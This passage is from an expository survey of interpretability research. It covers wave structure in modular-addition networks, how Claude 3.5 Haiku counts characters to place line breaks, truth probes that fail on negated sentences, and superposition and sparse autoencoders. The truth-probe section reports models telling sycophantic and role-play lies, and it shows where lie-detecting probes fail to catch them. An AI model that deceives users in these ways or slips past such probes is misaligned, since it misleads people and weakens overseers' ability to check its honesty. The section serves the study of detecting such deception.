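*Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves that fully random phases also work in a wide enough layer, because the neurons' average contribution approaches its expected value. But neither paper gives a tight bound for a particular trained ReLU network. Yip and colleagues suspect that regions with too many samples partly cancel neighbouring regions with too few, but they don't know how to calculate this effect efficiently.

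### A second wave in each neuron

The integral gives the Pizza formula, which explains only 86 per cent of the variation in the network's final scores. The Clock formula, which lacks the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, explains 98 per cent. When Yip and colleagues kept only the contribution of the absolute-value part, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent and the Clock formula 85 per cent.

They attribute the difference to a smaller second wave in each neuron. In about 84 per cent of neurons across their networks, it has twice the main frequency. Its phase is about twice the main phase plus half a turn. This wave matches the frequency of the output weights, so it no longer cancels in the z/2 part of the ReLU. It adds a term proportional to

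−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra term, −cos(w(a − b)), helps most where the Pizza is weakest. For 20 + 50 at frequency 1, the Pizza's factor is 0.03 and the extra term is almost 1. For 40 + 30, the Pizza's factor is 0.86 and the extra term is −0.48. The term strengthens weak scores and reduces strong ones, which makes the total more like the Clock's without using the Clock's multiplication step.

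Zhong and colleagues had already noticed that the main circles had companion circles, on which numbers nearly opposite each other on the main circle became neighbours. They concluded that the companions mattered little because a network restricted to them was right only 16.7 per cent of the time, but a correction can improve the main signal even if it performs poorly alone. The companions may also explain why the Pizza formula fitted so well when they isolated a single circle, since doing so removes its companion.

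The second wave does not fully explain the remainder. The main and second waves pass through the ReLU together, and Yip and colleagues have no simple formula for their combined effect on the ReLU's absolute-value part. They found some structure in a third wave in one group of neurons, but none in a fourth wave. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* also reports small extra waves in ReLU networks that began training with one frequency per neuron, but in the input weights these appeared at three and five times the main frequency, not twice.

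## Counting characters in a line: many features read as one curve

In the hidden layer of the addition network, single neurons meant little until researchers treated them as samples of a curve. A study of Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar simplification. It first used many separate features to describe how the model places line breaks, then redescribed much of the process using a few smooth curves. Anthropic published the study in October 2025 and an archival version in January 2026.

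### The task

Emails, court rulings and source code often keep every line below a fixed width, so a model trained on such text has to predict line breaks as well as words. The model's input is only a list of token numbers, which don't indicate how many characters each token contains. To place a break correctly, the model needs the number of characters already on the line, the maximum width and the length of the next word.

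Gurnee and colleagues' main example is a sentence about engineers choosing a metal, with at most 50 characters per line. The third line so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, which leaves eight. The word "aluminum" and the space before it need nine, so the correct prediction is a line break. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which fits. Haiku gets both versions right.

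To test Haiku systematically, the researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

### A graph of features

The first account used a feature dictionary, a separately trained model that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a set of 10 million. The researchers then graphed how the active features excite or inhibit one another on the aluminum prompt.

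Two position features were active on the word "called", one that responds when the line has between 35 and 55 characters and one that responds between 45 and 65. Other features, on the token for the previous line break, represent the width of the line before it. The position and width features activate features for the space remaining. These combine with a feature for the word "aluminum" to activate another feature that makes a line break more likely and "aluminum" less likely. A different family of features has the opposite effect when the next word only just fits.

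The graph shows the intermediate quantities and the order in which the model computes them, but each quantity is spread over a family of features. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features for the position in the line alone. Each is active over its own range of character counts, and the ranges widen towards the end of long lines.

### Ten features along one curve

At most counts, two neighbouring position features are active, one fading as the other grows. Their sum therefore moves gradually from one feature's direction to the next, which suggested that the ten features mark out a single manifold.

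To test this, the researchers averaged the residual stream after layer 2 over all tokens with the same count, which gave 150 average activations. They applied principal component analysis and found that six directions held 95 per cent of the variance in these averages. In the space of those six directions, the averages form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three dimensions. Reconstructing the activations from the ten features alone gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the features.

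The 95 per cent figure is for averages, which leave out most of the differences between tokens with the same count. When the researchers trained probes to identify the exact count from individual tokens, the typical error was five characters.

Dictionaries of three different sizes produced features with very similar ranges, so the division into ten features is not arbitrary either. But some features did split further. Three of these cover roughly the same stretch of the line but respond differently depending on the line's total width.

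### Why an accurate linear probe doesn't show a straight line

A linear probe can predict the character count from the residual stream after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, so it accounts for 98.5 per cent of the variation in the count. This shows that the count can be read by projecting onto one direction, but the counts need not lie along a straight line. They could lie along a curve and still give this result.

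Suppose the 150 counts were evenly spaced around half a circle, with the angle θ rising from 0 to π. Each count sits at the point (cos θ, sin θ). The sine is the same on both sides of the midpoint, so it doesn't help a linear probe, which has to rely on the cosine. For many evenly spaced points, its score is the squared covariance of θ and cos θ, divided by the product of their variances:

R² = (2/π)² / (½ · π²/12) = 96/π⁴ ≈ 0.986.

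With 150 points, including both ends, the score is 0.985, the same as for Haiku. The example shows that a linear probe can score almost perfectly on a strongly curved code, although Haiku's curve isn't a semicircle. A helix could score even higher, because one of its coordinates can increase steadily with the count while the other two trace a circle.

A straight line would also be a poor way to store 150 counts. If neighbouring counts must be spaced widely enough to stay distinct despite noise, the vectors for high counts become very long. The model's rescaling steps then remove most of the differences in length. A curve can keep the counts apart without making any vector much longer than the others.

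Packing the curve into a few dimensions also makes it ripple. The vectors for neighbouring counts are similar. As the gap between counts grows, their vectors point in partly opposite directions, then become slightly similar again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its near neighbours and repelled the rest. The ripples can therefore be explained without anything specific to line breaks.

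### Turning one curve against another

The model stores the width of the previous line on a similar curve. Attention heads compare a point on the count curve with a point on the width curve to detect that the current line is nearly full.

An attention head applies one table of weights to the current token's activation and another to the activation of each earlier token. It then multiplies the two resulting lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products to get a score for that earlier token. The higher the score, the more the head attends to the token.

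If both quantities lay on straight lines, the score would be proportional to the count times the width. A nearly full line with 49 of 50 characters would score 2,450, but a half-empty line with 42 of 100 would score 4,200, so no threshold on the score would identify full lines at every width.

On a circle, the comparison is easy. In a simplified version, each character is worth 2.4 degrees, so that 150 characters make a full turn. If the head turns the count curve forward by five characters, the score for count i and width k is

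score = cos(2.4° × (i + 5 − k)).

For a width of 50, the score is 0.50 at a count of 20 and 0.99 at a count of 42. It peaks at 1 when the count is 45, five characters before the line is full. The same rotation works for any width because the score depends only on the difference between the width and the count.

The real heads, called "boundary heads", do something close to this. Before a boundary head applies its weights, the vectors for count and width are most alike when the two numbers are equal, but even then their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. Afterwards, the similarity peaks close to 1, when the width is slightly larger than the count. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

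One attention head isn't enough to determine how many characters are left in the line, since its output can be nearly the same with five left as with 17. The model uses several heads with different offsets, each most sensitive over a different range. Their outputs add up to a curve that spaces the possible counts evenly. Two directions hold 92 per cent of the variance in the combined output.

### The decision to break the line

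The model still has to compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. About 90 per cent of the way through its layers, it represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular subspaces, along curves that are only moderately bent.

If we treat the curves for the space remaining, r, and the length of the next word, w, as straight lines, the activation contains r·u + w·v, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. Taking the dot product with u − v gives r − w, which is negative when the word doesn't fit. With 8 characters left, "aluminum" gives 8 − 9 = −1 and "tin" gives 8 − 4 = 4, counting each word's space. If both quantities shared one direction, the activation would contain only their sum. The model then couldn't distinguish a four-character word with eight characters left from an eight-character word with four left, although only the second needs a line break.

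Gurnee and colleagues used the average activations to find a separating plane, then tested it on real text. The plane had an AUC of 0.91, which means that, given one token that a line break should follow and one that it shouldn't, the plane ranks them correctly 91 per cent of the time. Some errors arise because the model can't always predict the next word. The researchers also think this step has complexity that they could not see, such as how the model handles words made of several tokens.

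### How the model builds the count

The process that produces the count is less tidy. Several attention heads in the first layer each use the previous line break as a reference point. One head attends to the break for about four tokens, and while it does, its output favours counts between 5 and 20 characters. Once it stops attending to the break, its output favours a count of about 40, adjusted up or down if recent tokens are longer or shorter than average.

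Each of these heads writes along a nearly straight line, and only their sum is curved. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Adding the second layer's heads, for a total of 11, raises this to 0.97. Gurnee and colleagues call this the most complicated mechanism they studied. As in Othello, many approximate rules can together produce a variable with a simple description.

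### Interventions and misleading characters

To check whether the model uses the count curve, the researchers erased the directions that contain it at a single early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break, but not elsewhere. For a baseline, they erased random subspaces of the same size.

In a more precise test, they changed the count on the aluminum prompt. If a is the activation and μ_c is the average activation for count c, the edit is

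a′ = a − μ_42 + μ_c.

The researchers tried a range of values for c, editing the last two tokens at three adjacent early layers. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the activation was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. They could also raise or lower the probability of a break by editing the two-dimensional code for the remaining space.

A third test used only ordinary text. Some of the counting heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that in files that list changes to computer code, these heads attended to the characters @@ instead. They inserted @@ into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the lines. The heads then attended to @@ as well as the previous line break, and the model no longer reliably predicted the next one.

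They then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most pairs moderately reduced the probability of a line break from its original 0.79, and a break usually remained the top prediction. A few pairs had a large effect, and most of those are common in code or used as separators. Pairs that drew more attention away from the previous line break tended to reduce the probability more.

This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers used it to predict a mistake that nobody would expect from the task alone. The comparison of 180 pairs is weaker, since it used a single prompt. Code-like characters might also make a break less likely for another reason, such as by suggesting text with no fixed width.

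### The complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues regard both accounts as true. The ten features describe where an activation lies on the curve, and the curve describes what the features have in common. Both accounts can also describe the boundary heads, the first as interactions between features and the second as a rotation.

The geometric description is modestly shorter for storage alone, where six directions and the shape of a curve replace ten features. The saving is larger for the comparison between count and width. If ten features represented each quantity, a full description of one boundary head would need 100 interactions, while the geometric description needs one rotation, with an offset of a few characters. The researchers call the added complexity of stopping at the longer description a "complexity tax".

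Unlike the claim that the Othello network stored colours nonlinearly, which was wrong, the feature account remains correct. The ten features trace almost the same curve as the averages, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer either account. The shorter account is also incomplete. For the steps that involve word meanings, such as predicting "aluminum", Gurnee and colleagues relied entirely on features.

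Some researchers doubt that the curve is more basic than the separate features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues that curves for dates and colours can arise from separate features that tend to be active together. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a competing explanation in which compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features produces a circle. The shape alone can't show whether a network has one curved feature or many straight ones. The case for the curve in Haiku depends more on how simply the curve describes the boundary heads.

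### Probing for the wrong quantities

Before using the feature graph, the researchers tried to understand the task with only probes and interventions, and made little progress. In hindsight, they were training probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They also didn't expect the width to appear only on the line-break tokens, and they began with probes that looked for a single direction.

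The team learned from the features which quantities to look for. Dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the team could see how they differed only after measuring them on text wrapped at known widths. Nanda had likewise found better labels for the Othello probe by examining individual neurons.

The method depended on knowing that the variable was a character count, which the researchers could calculate for every token. They say the geometric approach takes researchers a lot of time and is hard to apply to concepts without a known scale. They also did not establish how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. The study covers only one model, whose weights are not public.

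### Curves in other models

Other researchers have since repeated parts of the study on models with public weights. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar curves in most of the models it tested, but in fewer dimensions and later layers. Three directions accounted for at least 93.9 per cent of the variance in every model except GPT-2. The R² of the best linear probes ranged from 0.36 for GPT-2 to 0.87 for Gemma-2-9B. Model size did not explain the differences in performance. The largest GPT-2 model correctly predicted only 19.7 per cent of line breaks, compared with 63.8 per cent for the smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech suggests that the training data matters more.

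Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether the curve affects Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. Erasing the three directions that contain the curve sharply increased the model's errors, while erasing three random directions had almost no effect. They then trained the model to bring its activations closer to a perfect helix, without training it on where to break lines. This reduced the average gap between its line breaks and the target width from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on the task reduced it to 4.6.

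But when Todd and colleagues copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. The helix is part of how Llama places line breaks, but the training must also have improved something outside those three directions.

The pattern extends only partly to other quantities. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) examined four tasks in three open models. They report one-dimensional curves for the depth of nested brackets and the column of a table, but no coherent curve for the size of numbers. The bracket result is less clear than it sounds, because in one model the average activations for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical. A single direction could therefore account for most of the variance just by separating depth 0 from the rest.

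A model may also represent a quantity along a curve without using the curvature. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct which of two numbers was larger. The model's representations of the numbers lay on a curve, but changing the activation along one straight direction per number was enough to change the answer. An attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, and MLP neurons then compare them.

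This is compatible with the account of Haiku. Qwen makes the comparison in neurons, which can use the difference between two straight codes. Haiku's boundary heads compare count and width through an attention score, which multiplies them, and a curve has an advantage there. Haiku's final decision is closer to Qwen's method and uses two nearly straight codes in perpendicular directions. Hindupur and colleagues caution that their edits show which directions are sufficient to change the answer, but not that the model needs them.

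### Finding curves automatically

Gurnee and colleagues called for methods that could find such curves without a researcher knowing the variable in advance. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied why feature dictionaries break curves up. A dictionary could represent a curve with a few features that are active everywhere on it, like the axes of a graph, or with many features that each cover one stretch. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found an inefficient mixture of the two, with many more features than the curve has dimensions. For the concept of calendar years, most dictionaries had some features that recur every ten years and others that carry information about the decade.

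To put the pieces back together, Bhalla and colleagues looked at which features are active at the same time. They set s_i to +1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't, and fitted the model

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i),

where the first sum runs over pairs of features. The number h_i accounts for how often a feature is active overall, and J_ij measures the direct link between two features. J_ij is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if they avoid each other. Both can indicate a shared curve, since features for distant stretches of it are rarely active at once. Comparing the features' directions, a more obvious method, failed to recover the groups.

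The procedure recovered known structures for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific writing. But features that respond to several things can blur the groups, and Bhalla and colleagues call the method "a workaround, not a solution".

Other methods change the dictionary. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) activates directions in groups and tests this on artificial circles, spheres and helices. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the activation space into local regions, each with a few directions of variation. These methods could replace part of the manual search for a curve, but to explain line breaking, Gurnee and colleagues also had to find the heads that rotate the curve and test what happens when those heads attend to the wrong token.

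## Truth probes that failed on negated sentences

Researchers have also looked for a feature that represents whether a sentence is true, which is much harder to define than a character count. If a language model has such a feature, a probe could detect when the model outputs something that its activations represent as false.

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks, called probes, to separate true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. The probes also worked on topics they weren't trained on, so they seemed to detect a general feature for truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b. Probes trained on six other topics, such as animals and inventions, correctly classified 81 to 83 per cent of statements about scientific facts, depending on the layer.

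Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The same probes were right on only 37 to 41 per cent of the negated facts, which is worse than guessing. A larger training set, which included the unnegated version of every test statement and 550 negated statements about companies, raised accuracy to only 53 to 60 per cent.

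A method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels failed too. It trains a probe on pairs of a statement and its negation, to score one near 1 and the other near 0, since only one can be true. In the last layer of LLaMA 30b, unnegated statements scored 0.968 on average and negated ones 0.035, although only about half of each group was true. The probe had learned to detect negation, and its accuracy at telling true statements from false ones was 55 per cent.

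Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the labelled probes had probably found a property that merely coincides with truth in the training data, such as being true and containing no negation. Marks and Tegmark then reported that linear probes trained on both affirmative and negated sentences did work on new topics. But it was unclear whether the model had one direction for truth or a separate one for each kind of sentence.

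### One direction for truth and one that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one. Let p, the polarity, be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Their model of an activation is

a ≈ μ + τ·g + τ·p·h,

where μ is the average activation for sentences with the same topic and polarity. The direction g always points from false to true. The direction h points from false to true for affirmative sentences, but from true to false for negated ones.

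A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can't tell g and h apart. With p = +1, the activation is μ + τ(g + h), so the average true sentence differs from the average false one by 2(g + h). The simplest linear probe uses g + h as its direction. If g and h are perpendicular, an affirmative sentence then scores, after we subtract μ,

τ(g + h)·(g + h) = τ(|g|² + |h|²).

For a negated sentence, the score is

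τ(g − h)·(g + h) = τ(|g|² − |h|²).

If h is shorter than g, the probe still works on negated sentences, but with a smaller margin. If they have the same length, it can't separate true from false. If h is longer, the probe reverses its verdicts. (The second formula holds at any angle, because the terms that multiply g by h cancel.)

Suppose g is (2, 0) and h is (0, 3), so the probe's weights are (2, 3):

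| Sentence | τ | p | τ·p | Activation minus μ | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | (2, 3) | 13 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −1 | (−2, −3) | −13 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | −1 | (2, −3) | −5 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 | (−2, 3) | 5 |

The probe gets both negated sentences wrong, while a probe with the weights (1, 0) would get all four right. Researchers can find that direction by training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences, because h then cancels out of the averages. Levinstein and Herrmann's larger training set had about 16,000 affirmative statements but only 550 negated ones. By the same calculation, a linear probe trained on it would learn roughly g + 0.93h. Their probes were nonlinear, so this is only a rough guide, but the imbalance may explain why the extra examples helped so little.

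Like a disc's colour in Othello, τ·p is a product of two signs. It is the truth value of the sentence without its "not". For "Paris is not in France", τ·p is +1 because Paris is in France.

These probes failed for a different reason than the probes of the Othello network, where colour had no direction of its own. In the model of Bürger and colleagues, τ and τ·p each have a direction, but their values are identical for affirmative sentences. Even a nonlinear probe trained only on those sentences couldn't learn which of the two the labels refer to.

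### Evidence for the two directions

Bürger and colleagues mainly studied LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. They used statements on six topics, including the locations of cities and the English meanings of Spanish words, and recorded the layer 12 activation at the last token of each statement. They fitted g and h on five topics and tested them on the sixth. Along g, the AUC was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated sentences, so true sentences almost always scored higher than false ones. Along h, it was close to 1 for affirmative sentences and close to 0 for negated ones, as the two-direction model predicts.

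They also averaged the activations of true and false sentences on each topic and applied principal component analysis. The first two components accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variance in these averages and nearly matched g and h, with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97. No large third component appeared when they added German translations and sentences joined by "and" or "or". But the two components accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variance in the original activations, and the researchers could still separate true from false statements about cities after removing both directions. The model therefore also has features that correlate with truth on only one topic.

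Five other models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families had a similar pair of directions. On new topics, a classifier based on g was right 94 per cent of the time, about the same as ordinary logistic regression trained on the same balanced data (95 per cent). This suggests that for simple facts, balancing the data matters more than using g.

The classifier did outperform logistic regression on lies told in role-play, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. It correctly sorted 94 per cent of 104 clear-cut replies into lies and truthful answers, while logistic regression managed 79 per cent.

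This account is shorter than a list of narrow truth features and explains an error that had looked like evidence against any general truth feature. But Bürger and colleagues didn't test LLaMA 30b and left interventions for later work, so the case for a reversal rests on accuracy in similar models.

### Layers and models where the verdict reverses

The formula predicts that a probe trained on affirmative sentences should fail only where h is at least as strong as g. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured both at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, h explained about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and g about 10 per cent. At layer 12, each explained about 33 per cent, and in the middle layers g explained more than h.

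Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUC near 0 on the negated versions, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. Their measurements still support the formula, since the changing strengths of g and h explain where the reversal occurs.

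They describe the early direction as capturing polarity, a surface feature. Polarity can't be the whole explanation, because the early probes separate true affirmative sentences from false ones almost perfectly, and all affirmative sentences have the same polarity. The other meaning of τ·p fits better. The model may first work out whether Paris belongs with France and only later account for the "not".

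Whether a probe works on negated sentences depends on the model as well as the layer. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative sentences and tested them on negated ones, counting any AUC above 0.5 as a success. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues link this to the models' general capability, but they tested only one layer per model, so the point where g is stronger may simply come at an earlier relative depth in the larger model.

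### Ruling out the wording

A truth probe could also succeed by detecting wording. Garg applied the floor method from the Othello study to Marks and Tegmark's published probes. The floor came from a classifier that was given only each statement's letter and word sequences. Within most datasets its accuracy was near chance, but on comparisons of two numbers it was right 97 to 99 per cent of the time. A high probe score on those comparisons is therefore little evidence of a truth feature.

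Transfer between datasets is a better test, because what a classifier learns about the wording of one seldom helps with another:

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording alone | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Cities, affirmative and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96–0.99 |

The second row shows that a probe trained on suitable data can work on negated sentences about a new topic, and that the wording can't explain this success. But Levinstein and Herrmann had also listed other properties a probe might detect instead of truth, such as "true and commonly believed". Tests on uncontroversial facts can't exclude these, because nearly all such facts are commonly believed.

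### Counting, arithmetic and exam questions

Probes do much worse when the model has to compute something before it can judge a statement. Poulis and colleagues tested statements claiming, for example, that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on these statements had an AUC of 0.82. A probe trained on a two-city version, which the model can judge by checking each city separately without counting, had an AUC of only 0.57 on the five-city statements. Similarly, probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

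These failures don't show that the model lacks a general feature for truth, because it may not know the answers to the harder questions. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the model's own answers. The harder statements were also longer, which could affect the probes.

The directions also depended on the prompt. When the researchers first asked the model whether the statement was correct, the directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without the question, but probes trained on arithmetic transferred better to simple facts. For probes trained on sums with two operations, the average AUC on those facts rose from a weak level to 0.96.

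Other studies instead probe for whether the model's own answer to a question is correct. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports nearly perpendicular directions for different tasks. Probes trained on a mixture of tasks still performed much worse on a task left out of the mixture. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compares directions for science questions, biology questions and questions about common misconceptions in five models. Most pairs had a cosine similarity between −0.17 and 0.17, and none exceeded 0.31.

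Cosine similarity can be misleading here, since it gives equal weight to directions along which the activations barely vary. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, corrected for this by comparing two probe directions v and w with

similarity = vᵀΣw / √((vᵀΣv)(wᵀΣw)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, a table of how their entries vary together. This measure explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56 per cent for ordinary cosine similarity. Nearly perpendicular directions are therefore weak evidence of separate features, but poor accuracy on a new task is still a problem for anyone who wants a universal truth detector.

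### Conversations and lies

The position of a false statement also affects how well probes detect it. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens trained probes on single statements and tested them on conversations with two models of about 8 billion parameters (*Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, 2025). The probes worked fairly well if the conversation ended with the lie, but poorly if small talk followed it. The classifier from Bürger and colleagues had the same weakness. Adding a closing request to check the conversation for lies improved transfer considerably. An unrelated request to count letters also helped, though less, so part of the benefit came from ending every conversation the same way.

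The direction may also change meaning during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that models can represent a claim as factual at the start and non-factual by the end, or the reverse. This happened with information relevant to the conversation, while the representation of generic facts was mostly stable.

Ying and colleagues tested a wider range of truths and lies in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Their probes transferred well between five kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds. They failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its earlier answer to agree with a user, with an AUC of about 0.55. They also failed when the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person. In that dataset, the researchers labeled true statements as lies because those statements went against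 what the user expected. The label is therefore another product of two signs, one for literal truth and one for the user's expectation. A probe trained on it scored only 0.28 on ordinary truths.

A probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence of a general direction. This result is compatible with the failures in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, where the training data left out the task used for testing. But it doesn't prove that the datasets share a feature. Suppose truth lies along u in one dataset and along a perpendicular direction v in another. A probe along u + v scores τ|u|² on the first and τ|v|² on the second, so it works on both.

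Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the activations of a smaller Llama model and measured how much it preferred correct answers over incorrect ones on 1,024 factual questions. On average, directions specific to one dataset increased the difference in log-probability by 0.05, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. They consider a similar explanation, that the general direction may be a mixture that is useful for probing but plays no part in how the model answers. The effects are small, though, and a test with only factual questions favours directions learned from facts.

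## Neurons that respond to unrelated things, read as mixtures of features

Researchers used the truth probes to look for a feature they had named in advance. To explain a whole layer, they have to divide its activations into parts without knowing what the parts are. Neurons are the obvious choice. Elhage and colleagues describe the ideal case, an image classifier in which each neuron responds to one visual property, such as the colour red.

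Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Describing a layer neuron by neuron therefore produces a list of mixtures, which gives little idea of what the layer computes.

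The cleaner reading takes features, rather than single neurons, as the unit of analysis. It treats each feature as a direction spread over many neurons. On this reading, a neuron looks incoherent because it contributes to many features at once. The argument against using single neurons as the unit has held up better than the argument for any particular replacement.

### Three colours in two dimensions

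Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with three colours stored in two neurons:

red = (1, 0), green = (−1/2, √3/2), blue = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The directions for red, green and blue are 120 degrees apart, and the dot product of any two is −1/2. Both neurons are polysemantic. The first is positive for red and negative for green and blue, while the second is positive for green and negative for blue.

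To read a colour, we take the dot product of the activation with that colour's direction and apply a ReLU:

| Colours present, each at strength 1 | Activation | Scores for red, green, blue | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

One colour alone is recovered exactly, because the ReLU removes the interference of −1/2. Two colours together are each recovered at half strength. All three together give the same activation as none, so no decoder could distinguish those two cases.

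The code therefore works well only if the features are rare. Suppose each colour is present 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. When at least one colour is present, it is the only one in 99 per cent of cases. If each is present half the time, that figure falls to 43 per cent. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) likewise argues that, in networks generally, interference cancels any benefit from superposition unless features are rare.

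With more features, some overlaps are positive, and removing them requires adding a small negative constant before the ReLU. If interference gives an absent feature a score of 0.1, adding −0.2 pushes it below zero, while a feature that is present still scores about 0.8. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, for suitable directions, this method identifies with high probability exactly which features are present. With d neurons and n features, it can handle up to on the order of d/log n features present at once.

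A linear probe has no threshold, so it can't remove the interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* calculates that when two features share one dimension, the best linear probe explains only half the variation in each, however rare they are. The same calculation gives two thirds for the three colours. A linear probe can therefore give mediocre results because features share dimensions, even though each feature has its own direction.

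Elhage and colleagues found triangles like this one and other regular shapes in small networks they trained, but cautioned that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. If two neurons store two perpendicular features at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap.

Training can also favour mixed neurons directly. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single on-off neuron and four equally likely inputs, each followed by a different token. The average loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 if the neuron fires for one input and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if it fires for two, so the mixed neuron is better. This argument and failed experiments persuaded the team that they could not get clean neurons by training networks to keep few neurons active, so they decomposed an ordinary network after training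 instead.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of feature directions from unlabelled activations. It first encodes an activation x as a longer list of feature strengths:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e).

The ReLU sets many of these strengths to zero. The autoencoder then reconstructs the activation from the features that remain active:

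x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

The columns of W_d are the feature directions. Training adjusts both tables of weights and both lists of constants to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second keeps most features inactive. Each direction must have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the second term just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

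The colours show why the penalty helps. Green produces the activation (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary whose directions run along the two neurons' axes needs two active features to reconstruct it, with a total strength of 1.37. A dictionary that contains green's own direction needs only one, with a strength of 1. Both reconstruct green perfectly, but the penalty is smaller for the second.

The method assumes that features are rare and that each has a single direction. Training produces a dictionary even if those assumptions are false, so researchers need other evidence that the network uses the directions in it.

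### The 2023 comparison with neurons

Bricken and colleagues, a team at Anthropic, studied a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations, and focused on one with 4,096 features.

One author rated how well features and neurons could be explained, without knowing which were which. A mixed neuron can look clean if one examines only its strongest activations, so the rater saw examples from the whole range. The 412 ratings covered 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

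In a larger test, Claude wrote an explanation of each feature or neuron from examples. A language model then used the explanation to judge which tokens the feature or neuron made more likely. Its judgements were right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is better evidence than the ratings of activations alone, because the autoencoder was not trained on effects on the output.

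The features were also more reproducible than the neurons. The team trained a second transformer from different random starting weights and matched each feature to its closest counterpart in that model. The median correlation was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons.

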